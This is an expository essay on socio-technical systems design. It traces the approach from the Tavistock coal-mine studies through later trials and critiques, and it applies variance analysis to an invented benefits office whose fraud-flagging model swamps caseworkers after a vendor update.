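# Socio-technical systems design and the place of AI components in it

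## What a socio-technical system is

A socio-technical system is a set of people, their organisation and their technology, treated as one system that does a piece of work. Examples include a coal face, counting its miners, shifts and pay rules as well as its cutting machinery, and an office that uses software to help decide claims. The parts affect one another, so nobody can predict how the whole will perform by studying the people and the machines separately. Socio-technical systems design is the practice of designing the human and technical sides of work together, because performance and safety depend on how the two fit. It began in British coal mines around 1950, with researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London body that applied psychology and social science to practical problems.

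### An invented benefits office

The following case is invented, figures included. A benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and 20 of them are fraudulent. The office has bought a model from a vendor, a program trained on past claims, which flags the ones that look suspicious. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones:

- 20 × 0.80 = 16 true flags
- 980 × 0.05 = 49 false flags

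That makes 65 flags a day, about three in four of them on honest people's claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. Four fraudulent claims go unflagged.

Five caseworkers, with 35 hours a day between them, spend 30 minutes reviewing each flag and then decide the claim. Reviewing the day's 65 flags takes 32.5 hours, which leaves time for five more. When one caseworker is off sick, the other four can review only 56, and nine wait until the next day. Claimants can appeal against a decision. Managers set targets for the caseworkers, and a ministry sets the rules.

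### The two parts and their surroundings

In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute, described the social and technical systems as "the people and the equipment". The equipment may be soft as well as hard, so a fraud-detection model counts as equipment. Trist treated economic performance and job satisfaction as outcomes that depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together.

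Other writers divide the social from the technical differently. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, counts machines and the structure of the work as technical, and teams, coordination and delegated responsibility as social. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, a review of the literature, place an organisation's structure and relationships in the social part, but tasks, techniques and even skills in the technical part. On these definitions, the rule of 30 minutes per flag could count as either. Which one probably matters little, as long as whoever chooses the model also thinks about the rule. Trist's version is the easiest to apply. It treats the caseworkers, their targets and their division of labour as social, and the model, its threshold for raising a flag and the case-file software as technical.

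The reason for keeping two parts at all is that they behave differently. A designer can specify a machine from outside and treat anything unexpected as a malfunction. People improvise, and they can resist control, so a designer can influence a social system without ever fully specifying it. Abbas and Michael take this contrast from work by Fischer and Herrmann in 2011. Suppose that a caseworker notices that flags on seasonal workers are nearly always wrong and starts to skim them. No one planned that, and it may be sensible or disastrous, but it is now part of how the office detects fraud. (A trained model blurs the contrast somewhat, since its makers did not write its rules by hand either.)

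Both parts sit inside an environment. An open system exchanges things with its surroundings and has to stay steady as those surroundings change. The Tavistock researchers took the idea from a 1950 paper by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. In the benefits office, claims come in and decisions go out. If a factory closes nearby and claims rise to 1,200 a day, with the same share of fraud, the model will raise 78 flags, which will take 39 hours to review. The office will no longer be able to cope, even though nothing inside it has changed.

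Open-systems theory also introduced equifinality, the idea that a system can reach the same steady state from different starting points and by different designs. This gave the researchers a theoretical reason to doubt that any given machine requires one particular form of organisation. The theory was optimistic about stability, but Mumford reports that later critics do not expect every system to settle down and think some become more chaotic as they move from one state to the next.

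### Joint optimisation

Joint optimisation means designing the social and technical parts together for the best overall result, instead of perfecting one and fitting the other to it. The Tavistock group first spoke of a "best match" between the two. Fred Emery, an Australian member of the group, recast this as joint optimisation while working in Norway in the 1960s. According to Trist, Emery argued that people and equipment follow different laws but need each other to turn an input into an output, so optimising either one alone leaves the whole worse than it could have been. Trist and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim, quoted by Abbas and Michael, that the best whole tends to need parts that are each somewhat short of their own best.

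The claim fits into a line of notation. Let V(s, t) be the value of the whole when an organisation adopts social arrangement s and technology t, and let t* be the technology that scores best on technical measures alone. Then

max over s and t of V(s, t) ≥ max over s of V(s, t*).

The left side of the inequality represents joint design, and the right side represents the habit of choosing the machine first and then designing the rest of the system around it. The inequality holds trivially, because a search over all pairs includes every pair that contains t*. Socio-technical writers claim that the gap is often large enough to justify the effort of designing both parts at once, but only evidence from workplaces can settle that.

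The benefits office example shows how a gap can arise. Suppose the vendor offers a more sensitive setting, which catches 18 of the 20 frauds instead of 16 but flags 10% of honest claims. It raises 98 false flags, which brings the total to 116. Reviewing them all would take 58 hours, and the staff have 35. Managers can cut each review to 18 minutes or leave 46 flags unread. Either way, the office may still miss the extra frauds, and many more honest claimants come under suspicion. Someone who set the threshold, review time and staffing together might well keep the original setting, even though the more sensitive one looks better when judged only by frauds caught.

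Trist called the opposite habit the technological imperative. Engineers designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and everyone involved accepted this as the rule. Firms ignored the harm to people when planning and tried to make up for it afterwards, first with better pay and conditions and later with friendlier management. Trist doubted that this could work, and pointed to the Glacier Metal Company, where another Tavistock project had studied relations between managers and workers. Glacier's progressive personnel policies changed those relations a good deal, but the jobs themselves stayed the same and the split at the bottom of the hierarchy remained as wide as before.

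There is usually no agreed quantity to maximise, although the word "optimisation" suggests one. Baxter's *Socio-technical Systems* lists the lack of agreed success criteria among the standing problems of the approach, along with the suspicion that its humanistic values clash with managerial ones. Mumford's answer is that employees should define the human needs, and that these should carry the same weight as technical aims wherever possible. This helps with the caseworkers but does less for the 49 honest claimants whom the model flags each day, since they are not employees and the classic writers said little about people in their position. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, tries to address this by extending the older principles to people whom an AI system affects indirectly, and proposes that they should be able to shape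 its results or even veto them.

### The Haighmoor seam, 1949

The idea that a machine leaves room for choice came from a mine before it came from theory. Coal was Britain's chief source of power after the war, and the newly nationalised industry was in trouble: productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving, and absenteeism averaged 20%. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute was training six postgraduate fellows for fieldwork in industry and encouraged them, after a year, to revisit the industries they came from. One of them, Ken Bamforth, went back to a colliery in South Yorkshire and returned with news of an unusual way of working in a new seam, the Haighmoor. (Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), in *Reflections*, describe Bamforth as a former coal industry executive. Trist, who worked beside him, says he had been a miner, and that he used to work at this very colliery.)

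Most mechanised pits then used the longwall method, in which a large body of men worked a long coal face, each man had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Better roof control had made it possible to work the Haighmoor seam on short faces. The area general manager conceived the technical scheme, but the men, with union support, proposed how to staff it. They formed small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. They modelled this on the practice before mechanisation, when a small group was responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Trist visited the pit and found low absenteeism, few accidents and high output, in sharp contrast to the conventional parts of the same pit.

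Trist concluded that the miners and their manager had made an "organisational choice". They could have carried the usual arrangement over to the new seam with small changes, but they did not. Haighmoor is weak evidence that self-organised groups perform better, though. Trist's account gives no figures for the seam, it appeared some thirty years after the visit, and the groups had short faces and an improved roof as well as a new organisation. The regional coal board argued similarly at the time that such groups could never work on longwall faces, and it refused to let the research continue. Trist had no doubt that the board did so because it feared losing control just when it wanted more. A measured comparison on longwall faces in Durham later contradicted the board's technical argument.

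### Three levels

Trist held that socio-technical studies should cover three levels, each connected with the others.

The smallest is the work system, a bounded set of activities with a shared purpose, together with the people and equipment that carry them out. Trist's examples are a line department and a service unit. In the benefits office, the work system is the five caseworkers, the queue of flags and the software they use to clear it. Research on information systems commonly uses a looser definition by Alter (2002), and *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) adopts it. Alter's definition has "human participants and/or machines" perform the work, so it would include a fully automatic process, which Trist's would exclude because there would be no social part to fit to the machine.

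The next level above the work system is the whole organisation, which may be a plant, a corporation or a public agency. In this example, it is the benefits office, including its managers, budget and way of handling appeals. The widest level is society, where Trist placed industrial sectors, communities and institutions that operate across a country. This level includes the ministry and the market in which vendors sell fraud models.

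A decision at one level can undo a good design at another. In the East Midlands coalfield in the early 1950s, groups of 20 to 25 men with many skills and equal day wages used a new method of continuous mining and achieved unusually high output. Then the union negotiated special pay across the region for men who operated new equipment. That divided the groups, bonuses for other classes of worker divided them further, and within a year or two the old system was back, though the machinery had not required it. Similarly, if a ministry began to reward offices for the number of claims they refuse, it could change how caseworkers read a doubtful flag without any change to the model.

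### Later history, and a looser use of the word

Norwegian employers and unions adopted the idea in 1962 and later backed four large field experiments. Sweden followed, with between 500 and 1,000 projects under way by 1973, and Volvo's Kalmar plant replaced the moving assembly line with groups that each built a whole car. In the 1970s Mumford and others brought the approach to offices, where clerks helped to redesign their own jobs around new computer systems for invoicing and stock control. Much of the employers' interest had come from a shortage of labour. When recession ended the shortage, firms under pressure to cut costs turned to lean production, which standardises work processes and removes waste, and to business process re-engineering, in which management redesigns a process from end to end. Mumford, a lifelong advocate, later conceded that few of the projects had any long-term success.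 The idea continued in systems engineering, for which Baxter and Sommerville proposed a framework in 2011, and researchers have recently extended it to AI. Herrmann set out to revise eight socio-technical rules of thumb for AI because only one of the 13 cases used to test the originals had involved AI.

The term "socio-technical" has spread much further than the design method. Palmer's *Socio-technical Systems*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, notes that the field has no settled definition and that some engineers regard all systems as socio-technical. In AI policy, the term often signals any concern with the social causes or effects of a technology. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) quotes the US standards agency NIST as calling AI systems "inherently sociotechnical in nature". *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, another brief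 from the same research institute, Data & Society, suggests that the term may be among the most misunderstood in the field.

The broad usage has some value because it draws attention to the people a technical definition can leave out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, for defining a "system" in its glossary as AI models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. This definition omits users, so remedies such as training requirements or working protocols are overlooked too. Under it, the fraud-flagging system in the benefits office would include the caseworker's screen but not the caseworker.

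However, "society and technology together" is too large for a designer to redesign. The field's founders used the term "socio-technical" more narrowly. Emery reserved it for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for their output, and excluded those whose main business is to shape values or settle questions of power, even if they use machines on the side. Here the term stays close to that older sense and refers to people, organisation and technology that together do an identifiable piece of work. In the benefits office, that work runs from the flag through the review and the decision to the appeal, and the system includes the targets and rules that affect it.

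## How self-regulating work groups absorb disturbances

A self-regulating work group allocates its own tasks and corrects its own disturbances within agreed limits. Most disturbances are ordinary, such as a broken conveyor belt, a sick worker, or a job the last shift left half done. Under conventional supervision, the worker who meets the problem reports it or works around it, and a supervisor finds someone to fix it. In a self-regulating group, the people on the spot fix it and rearrange the rest of the work as needed. Trist argued that a group can control a wider range of disturbances than the same people could if each answered separately to a supervisor. According to this theory, the more of the important disturbances a group controls, the better its results and the more satisfied its members.

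To absorb disturbances, members of a self-regulating group must be able to do one another's jobs, have some reason to care about the work that follows their own, and know what is going on. Mumford, in *Socio-technical Design*, distinguishes semi-autonomous groups, which have the authority to make decisions but may lack the means, such as a good information system, from self-managing groups, which have both the authority and the knowledge. Many writers use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" interchangeably, and Trist thought that no group inside an organisation could be completely autonomous. The group still has a supervisor, who looks after its supplies and its dealings with other departments and leaves the work inside the group to its members.

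### Spare people or spare skills

To cope with disturbances, an organisation needs reserve capacity, which systems theorists call redundancy. Emery described two ways of providing it. Under redundancy of parts, designers break the work into jobs narrow enough for anyone to learn quickly, and the organisation keeps or hires spare people to fill gaps. Under redundancy of functions, each person can do several jobs, so the reserve is the skills the group already has. Trist associated redundancy of parts with conventional bureaucracy, and thought that only redundancy of functions made an organisation flexible enough for rapid change.

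Suppose the benefits office splits each 30-minute review into an 18-minute check of the documents and a 12-minute call to the claimant. Three caseworkers only check documents and two only make calls. On a normal day they can finish all 65 flags, which take 19.5 of the checkers' 21 hours and 13 of the callers' 14. If one caller is off sick, the other can make only 35 calls in seven hours, so 30 flags wait until the next day, while the checkers have time to spare. If all the caseworkers could do both tasks, only nine flags would wait, as when each caseworker handled whole reviews.

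The office could hire a spare caller instead. It would then need a spare checker too, since checkers can also fall ill, and on most days neither would have much to do. Cross-training avoids that expense but creates no extra hours, so nine flags still wait. The training also takes time, and some work requires skills too complex for everyone to learn. Trist cites Herbst, who had studied a single coal-face team in detail, on groups of specialists whose skills only partly overlap. Such groups can cover some absences but not all.

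### Two coal faces in Durham

The arithmetic leaves out motive, and the best-known study of self-regulating groups suggests that motive matters a good deal. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits. It is a revised version of two chapters from their 1963 book on the Durham mines. Each panel had two 80-yard coal faces, one on each side of a central tunnel.

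Both panels worked a three-shift cycle. Men on one shift cut under the coal with an electrical machine, cleared out the cut, drilled the coal and broke it from the face with explosives. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal on to a conveyor and set supports under the newly exposed roof. Pullers then moved the conveyor forward, while stonemen enlarged and extended the tunnels. Each task depended on how the previous one had left the face, so a shift that fell behind caused problems for the next.

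On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with one main task and its own pay agreement. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and took little care over how their roof supports would affect the pullers. Pullers left old supports lying where the cutting machine had to pass. Because the company paid for the extra work, no one had much reason to object. Work outside the normal cycle took up 32% of the men's time at the face. The researchers judged 7 percentage points of this unavoidable and attributed the other 25 to one group making work for another.

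The 41 men on the other panel practised what miners called composite working. They formed one team, shared one pay packet equally and took joint responsibility for everything. Most could do several jobs, and they rotated tasks and shifts under a scheme of their own. A group that finished early started the next task, which the conventional groups could not do because the next task belonged to somebody else. If the cycle fell behind, the composite team worked faster or did the most urgent tasks first. On the conventional panel, only managers could respond, by paying the pullers to finish the filling and sending in extra men.

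| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule after the filling shift | 0% | 22% |
| Absence, all causes (share of possible shifts) | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
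| Output per manshift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Share of estimated potential, after allowance for haulage | 78% | 95% |
| Weeks run before a lost cut | 12 | 65 |

The composite panel also changed the work of supervisors and managers. First-line supervisors on the conventional panel spent much of their time bargaining over a price list of 170 items. The composite panel's list had seven, so its supervisors had more time to attend to safety and prepare for the next shift's needs. One of the three shift managers was no longer needed. The manager of the pit said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Some supervisors were less pleased and felt that their jobs had vanished.

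### How much of the gap was organisation?

Output per manshift was 51% higher on the composite panel, but the panels did not have equal coal to work with. The composite one had 26 inches of coal to the other's 21, along with a thicker band of stone. It also had better haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced at full efficiency, and compared its actual output with that:

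- conventional: 3.5 ÷ 4.5 = 78%
- composite: 5.3 ÷ 5.6 = 95%

On this measure the composite panel did about 22% better, less than half the raw difference. The researchers thought the allowance for haulage was if anything too generous to the conventional panel, since that panel's constant delays took men away from maintaining the haulage. Without the allowance, the conventional panel reached only 67% of its potential. All these percentages depend on the researchers' own estimates of what was possible. Trist later summarised the result as 25% more output on a face "similar in every respect" except its organisation, a stronger claim than the original study supports.

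The researchers compared only one pair of panels, picked as the most extreme forms of organisation they had met. They acknowledged this, and claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. They expected the better conventional faces to outperform the poorer composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, so it may have started with keener or more capable men. At another panel, the group never managed to regulate itself, and its manager had to involve himself heavily.

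The most serious difficulty is that pay and the division of labour changed together, so the study cannot show how much either would have achieved alone. A man on the composite panel received an equal share of the team's earnings, up to 42% of which depended on output. This gave him a direct financial reason to help the next shift, whereas the conventional miner had a financial reason to ignore it.

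### Two composite panels under the same pay agreement

The same researchers avoided part of this problem in a second comparison, between the composite panel and a neighbouring composite panel in the same pit. The two used the same technology and haulage, had equally qualified teams of 41, and worked under the same pay agreement. But the neighbouring team had developed habits closer to conventional ones. Its men tended to stick to one task in one place, although the agreement allowed them to move. The men on the original panel rotated freely.

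Both teams did well, losing a combined 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles over 20 months. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, a small but consistent advantage of 20 or 30 tons a week. Its absence rate was 8%, compared with 10% for the team with fixed jobs and 12% for the whole pit.

The larger difference appeared in the last five months, when the seam deteriorated and the men had to shift more stone in less time. The number of single days off doubled on the fixed-job panel but hardly changed on the rotating panel. The researchers traced this to how the teams dealt with delay. Men with fixed jobs felt responsible for their own shift and tried to clear any backlog before handing over, however heavy it was. Men who rotated knew what each shift could reasonably manage, and let a backlog run for two or three shifts before clearing it. The rotating team also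 moved men around more, so nobody did the worst work for long. When conditions became very bad, it moved them less and kept the most experienced men in the most critical places.

Pay cannot explain these differences, since it was the same on both panels. Rotation seems to have done more to protect the men than to raise output. But this comparison covers only two teams of 41 men each, and other differences between them could have played a part. It also does little to explain the much larger gap between the composite and conventional panels, where pay did differ.

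### Kelly's objection

In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978), John Kelly re-examined the case studies behind the theory and argued that researchers had seriously underestimated pay incentives as a cause of both the economic and the psychological changes. He thought the groups' autonomy was limited and subordinate to economic aims. He also thought the term "joint optimisation" had so little connection with practice that "intensification of labour" should replace it. In *Job redesign* (1979), he extended the argument to other ways of redesigning jobs. For most employees, he attributed the improvements in performance to pay, control, the elimination of labour and better methods, and he counted harder work and lost jobs as disadvantages for workers. He conceded that his own theory had methodological and conceptual weaknesses.

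The Durham evidence gives him some support, including the 42% bonus, the shift manager's lost post and the men's workload as the seam declined. By the end, fillers on the composite panels were handling 17.5 tons per manshift. Their bonus depended only on the volume of coal, but they were shovelling more and more stone, so they worked faster for less reward per ton lifted. Geology was at least partly responsible, and a conventional team would have met the same stone. But self-regulation did not protect the men from its effects, and they had no say over the deeper cut that managers ordered to keep up production.

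The East Midlands groups, however, had done well without any bonus, though they also had a new mining method. Pay and organisation may not be rival explanations. A shared bonus gives a filler a reason to help the pullers, but he can do so only if he knows their job and the rules allow it. Without the bonus, a cross-trained filler might not have been especially inclined to help. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test all four combinations of shared or separate pay and shared or separate tasks, and the main Durham comparison covers only two.

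Kelly also attacked the idea of organisational choice, arguing that there was little to choose between because the case studies had shown only one form, the autonomous group, to be superior. This objection seems weaker, because the Durham pits ran both forms of organisation with the same cutting technology. The machines therefore did not dictate the organisation, even if one form was worse.

Beekun's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 17 earlier studies, was the closest thing to a statistical reply. Productivity rose more where the intervention included extra pay incentives, as Kelly would have expected. It also rose more where groups were fully autonomous than where they had partial or no autonomy, as Trist would have expected. The pattern of gains over time counted against a Hawthorne effect, a temporary improvement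 caused by people's response to being in an experiment. However, interventions that differed in pay probably differed in other respects too, and 17 studies are not many for separating these effects.

Beekun found that interventions that changed both the technology and the organisation led to smaller productivity gains than those that changed only the organisation. New machinery may have caused disruption that had not yet passed, but the result does not support the idea that changing both together produces the largest benefit.

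### Norway and later trials

In Norway, researchers, employers and unions set out to create something like the composite working that the Durham researchers had found already in use. The programme began after the left of the union movement demanded workers' control. The research team, which included Trist and Emery, first studied companies with workers on the board. Board representation had made no difference to performance or to alienation on the shop floor, so the team proposed giving workers a direct say over their own jobs. *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*, a 1969 conference paper republished in 2018, gives the terms on which the national employers' federation and the trade unions agreed to sponsor this. The men were to have more discretion and influence over their work, but neither side would sacrifice the rising standard of living. The paper describes partly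 autonomous groups as more promising than just enlarging individual jobs.

Field experiments followed in industries including metalworking and paper. Starting in 1964, a group of workers, technicians and supervisors at the Hunsfoss paper and pulp mill diagnosed the faults in their own department, which led to a nine-step method of analysis. Three of the four main experiments lasted. The experiments are less useful as evidence about output, because Trist's account gives no production figures for them and because the organisers deliberately chose industries that were doing badly, some of which might have recovered anyway. Norway was also an unusually favourable setting, with stable industrial relations and strong egalitarian traditions.

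In 1982, William Pasmore and three colleagues reviewed 134 socio-technical projects. Most reported success, though few had changed the technology. A high success rate in published case studies is hard to interpret because companies and consultants have little reason to write up their failures.

Toby Wall, Nigel Kemp, Paul Jackson and Chris Clegg published a more demanding test in 1986. They followed production workers at a new British confectionery factory for more than two years and compared those in autonomous groups with those in conventional jobs. The groups had a lasting effect on satisfaction with the work itself, but no clear effect on motivation or performance. The company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors. This looks rather like Kelly's elimination of labour and the redundant shift manager in Durham, although the miners' own output seems to have improved there as well.

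In a study of semi-autonomous teams, Morgeson and colleagues list three studies with positive results, one with negative results, and three with mixed results, including the confectionery trial. They argue that the effect of moving to teams depends on the organisation around the teams.

The largest recent synthesis is more favourable to autonomy. *Putting the team in the driver's seat* (Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez‐Mulé, 2022) combined 415 effect sizes from 69 studies of about 6,035 teams. Teams with more autonomy tended to get tasks done better and get along better, which in turn was associated with better performance and attitudes. Some of these associations may run the other way, since managers probably give more freedom to teams that are already doing well.

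They found that autonomy improved task performance less when the work was routine. This makes sense if autonomy helps mainly by letting people deal with the unexpected, and it suggests that the benefits office would gain less from self-regulation if most flags were much alike. They also found that the effect of autonomy did not depend on how closely members' tasks were connected. This is harder to reconcile with the coal studies, where the argument for composite working began from the fact that one man's carelessness made extra work for another.

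Research on whole teams that redesign their work remains fairly thin. In *A Systematic Scoping Review of Team-Level Job Redesign in Organizations*, Edelmann, Bakker and Derks (2026) screened 12,946 studies published since 2000 and found only 90 that qualified. They aimed to map the field, so they did not assess the quality of the 90 studies or combine the results. They note that most job redesign studies still focus on individuals.

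### Why successful groups disappeared

Many self-regulating groups did not last. Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania studied the work teams in one very large organisation and found that only two remained of the 90 that had existed at some time over ten years. Trist's main explanations were layoffs in the recession of the mid-1970s, which broke up some of the teams, and lack of support in the wider organisation. When the person who had started a team moved on, the team faded away, even if it had been economically successful.

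Two out of 90 is hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary work groups survived the same layoffs. Managers might also have dropped the teams because they saw little benefit. Trist meant his remark about economic success to rule this out, but he gives no figures. In other cases, managers did turn away from groups that had performed well. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it was closing pits and negotiating a national pay agreement, and did not want to disturb either. In 1953, workers at the Calico textile mills in Ahmedabad, India, reorganised themselves into groups, and the results surpassed expectations. When Trist asked a veteran union leader in 1976 why other mills had not copied them, the leader replied that the owners did not want to share power.

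Opposition could come from other workers too. In the 1970s an American coal mine tried an autonomous section, with good results for productivity and safety, and then started a second. Experienced men withdrew their bids for the second section at the last moment, so some inexperienced recruits won places on it and received the top rate of pay. This broke no seniority rules, but miners outside the two sections resented it. The union split over the issue, and the attempt to extend the groups to the whole mine failed.

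Calico extended group working from its automatic looms to its non-automatic ones. In the non-automatic sheds, training lapsed and new middle managers knew little about how the groups had begun, while senior managers became preoccupied with marketing and diversification. Those sheds gradually went back to conventional working. The automatic sheds kept their groups and, by Trist's account, their high performance.

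## Variance analysis and the design principles

To help create self-regulating groups in Norwegian factories, the researchers needed a way to find out which disturbances mattered and who could control them, so they developed the nine-step analysis at the Hunsfoss paper mill. According to Trist, it had to satisfy academics but be simple enough for workers, managers and specialists to use on their own after some practice.

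Most of the analysis concerns variances, which are departures from the expected state of the work or its materials, such as pulp that is too wet or a claim form with a page missing.

### The nine steps

1. Scan the main technical and social features of the department or plant.
2. Identify the unit operations, the stages at which the material or product changes state, whether people or machines change it.
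3. Find the key variances and how they affect one another.
4. Draw up a table of variance control, to see how far workers, supervisors and managers control each key variance, and which variances they import from outside or export to others.
5. Ask people how they see their roles, what else they could do and what prevents it.
6. Look at neighbouring systems, starting with support and maintenance.
7. Look at suppliers and users.
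8. Consider how management's policies and plans affect the department.
9. Make design proposals for the department, its neighbours or both. The team can return to an earlier step at any time.

These steps suit a paper mill, where a fault in the pulp travels down the line. A version for offices came later. Macroergonomics, the branch of ergonomics that deals with whole work systems instead of single machines and screens, also drew on the method. Kleiner (2006), in *Macroergonomics*, describes a ten-step version that adds a step for dividing functions between people and machines.

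Trist counts a variance as key if it significantly affects both output (its quantity or quality) and costs (operating or social). For Kleiner, an effect on any one of these is enough, and so are numerous links with other variances. Even so, he expects only 10 to 20% of variances to be key.

### A vendor update in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office's vendor sends out an update that raises the share of honest claims the model flags from 5% to 10%. The model still catches 80% of frauds.

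- 20 × 0.80 = 16 true flags
- 980 × 0.10 = 98 false flags
- 114 flags × 30 minutes = 57 hours of review

The caseworkers have 35 hours a day between them. If they review every flag, they can spend about 18 minutes on each, and shorter reviews probably lead to more wrong decisions. If they keep to 30 minutes, 44 flags a day go unreviewed, and after a five-day week the backlog is 220, more than three days' work. The update catches no extra fraud to make up for this.

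A team can draw a variance matrix to trace how one variance affects others. The one below follows the format in Kleiner's *Macroergonomic Analysis and Design for Improved Safety and Quality Performance* (1999). It lists the variances in order of occurrence, down the side and along the top. A cross means that the variance at the top of the column directly causes or worsens the one in that row.

| Unit operation and variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
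|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: 1. Wrong or missing claim data | – | | | | | | |
| Scoring: 2. Too many flags on honest claims | × | – | | | | | |
| Review: 3. More flags than hours to review them | | × | – | | | | |
| Review: 4. Reviews too short | | | × | – | | | |
| Decision: 5. Wrong refusals | × | × | | × | – | | |
| Decision: 6. Late decisions | × | | × | | | – | |
| Appeal: 7. More appeals than usual | | | | | × | | – |

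The update has changed variance 2. With more honest claims flagged, caseworkers don't have enough hours to review every flag properly, so reviews are short or decisions are late. Short reviews lead to wrong refusals, which lead to appeals. Column 2 also has a cross in row 5 because even careful reviewers make some mistakes, and they now review twice as many honest claims.

All the crosses lie below the diagonal because each variance here affects only later ones. In offices, later variances often affect earlier ones too. If caseworkers also had to prepare the files for appeals, a rise in appeals would leave them fewer hours for reviews, and column 7 would need a cross in row 3. Larger matrices also take more work. Kleiner's own example, for a manufactured product, lists 35 variances in ten unit operations, which gives the team 595 pairs to consider even if it ignores the effects of later variances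 on earlier ones.

The control table comes next. Kleiner's version covers where people correct each variance, who is responsible, what they do now, and what tools, information and skills they would need. The table below also gives each variance's origin, to show which ones somebody has passed on.

| Variance | Arises in | Comes to light in | Who controls it now | Present response | What better control would take |
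|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many flags on honest claims | Scoring, in the vendor's update | Review | Nobody in the office | None | Notice of updates, a count of false flags, power to refuse an update |
| More flags than hours | Review | Review | Caseworkers, within their 35 hours | Hurry, or let flags wait | A say over how many flags arrive |
| Wrong refusals | Decision | Appeal | Whoever hears the appeal | Reverse the decision | Appeal results for caseworkers |

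The false flags arise in the technical part of the system, but the caseworkers have to deal with them. They cannot change the model, and they cannot easily tell that it has changed. They notice a longer queue, but a rise in claims or in fraud would lengthen it too. Before the update, each caseworker reviewed 13 flags a day, of which about 10 were false. Now each gets through 14 at 30 minutes apiece, and about 12 are false, a difference that is easy to miss. Someone would have to total the office's records for a five-day week to see that false flags had risen from about 245 in 325 reviews to 301 in 350, or from 75% to 86%, which is too big a jump to put down to chance.

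The later steps widen the search. Caseworkers might say in interviews that their job is to clear the queue, because managers set targets for clearing it. In a neighbouring system, the computer unit may install updates without telling anyone. On the supply side, the vendor's contract may set no limit on false flags.

Three redesigns follow fairly directly. First, the office could hire enough caseworkers to review everything, but it would need nine instead of five (eight would be an hour short), and the four new salaries would not pay for any extra fraud detection.

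Alternatively, the office could test each update before accepting it by running the old and new versions on last week's 5,000 claims. The old version would flag 325 and the new one 570. Nobody would have reviewed most of the extra claims, so caseworkers would have to check a sample to learn whether the update had caught more fraud or just flagged more honest people. The office would also need a contract that let it refuse the update.

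Or the caseworkers could cap the flags at the 70 a day they can review properly, taking the highest-scoring claims if the model gives each claim a score. Reviews would stay at 30 minutes whatever the vendor did, but some fraudulent claims would go unreviewed. If the score couldn't distinguish fraudulent from honest claims among the 114, the top 70 would contain about 10 of the 16 fraudulent ones, and a better score would keep more of them.

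All three depend on someone else's consent. Kleiner notes that the analysts usually have no authority to make the changes they recommend.

### Limits of the method

Because a variance is a departure from what people expect, the analysis takes their expectations for granted. The 49 false flags a day that the update adds stand out. The office already had 49 a day, which were just as unwelcome to claimants, but it had come to regard them as normal. Kleiner borrows a distinction from the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming between special causes, which are abnormal, and common causes, which belong to normal operation. He advises dealing with special causes first, but an office that has just got its queue back under control may never get round to the common ones.

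The matrix also lists only variances that someone has thought of. This is a particular weakness with a trained model, which can fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

The method works best when the same steps recur in the same order. Austrom and Ordowich, in *Design of Nonroutine Work Systems*, trace this to its origins in process and manufacturing industries, where work was fairly routine. Reviewing flags is probably routine enough, but investigating an organised fraud ring is not, because each case may take a different course and there is no expected state to depart from. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the Digital Coal Mines* credits Calvin Pava's 1983 book on office technology with laying the foundation for socio-technical design of nonroutine work.

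There is little good evidence that the full procedure improves performance. Kleiner cites Hendrick, a leading advocate of macroergonomics, who reported in 1997 that macroergonomics projects improve performance by 60 to 90%, compared with 10 to 20% for traditional ergonomics. But a project that changes a whole organisation may well achieve more than one that changes a workstation, whatever method its designers use. In 1999 Kleiner called for more rigorous research to validate the approach.

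### Cherns's principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, tried to generalise the thinking behind such analyses. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976) contains nine principles, which he defended more on grounds of efficiency and reliability than of morality. According to Xu and Gao's *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024), his 1987 revision added principles on power and authority and on organising the transition to a new design.

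Several principles concern jobs and the support for them. Multifunctionality is another name for Emery's redundancy of functions. The principle of human values covers what makes a job worth having, such as reasonable demands, a chance to learn and an area in which workers make their own decisions. Support congruence means that management should reinforce the behaviour it wants. If managers want caseworkers to read flags carefully, they should not reward speed.

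Other principles concern the design process. Compatibility means that the process should match its aims, so an organisation that wants its staff to participate should let them help design their jobs. Under minimal critical specification, designers fix only what is essential and leave the rest to those who do the work. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, a history of socio-technical systems design, explains that this is meant to keep options open for future job-holders. In *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020) warn that designers may depart from the principle without noticing when they decide early, from their own assumptions, which tasks a machine will do.

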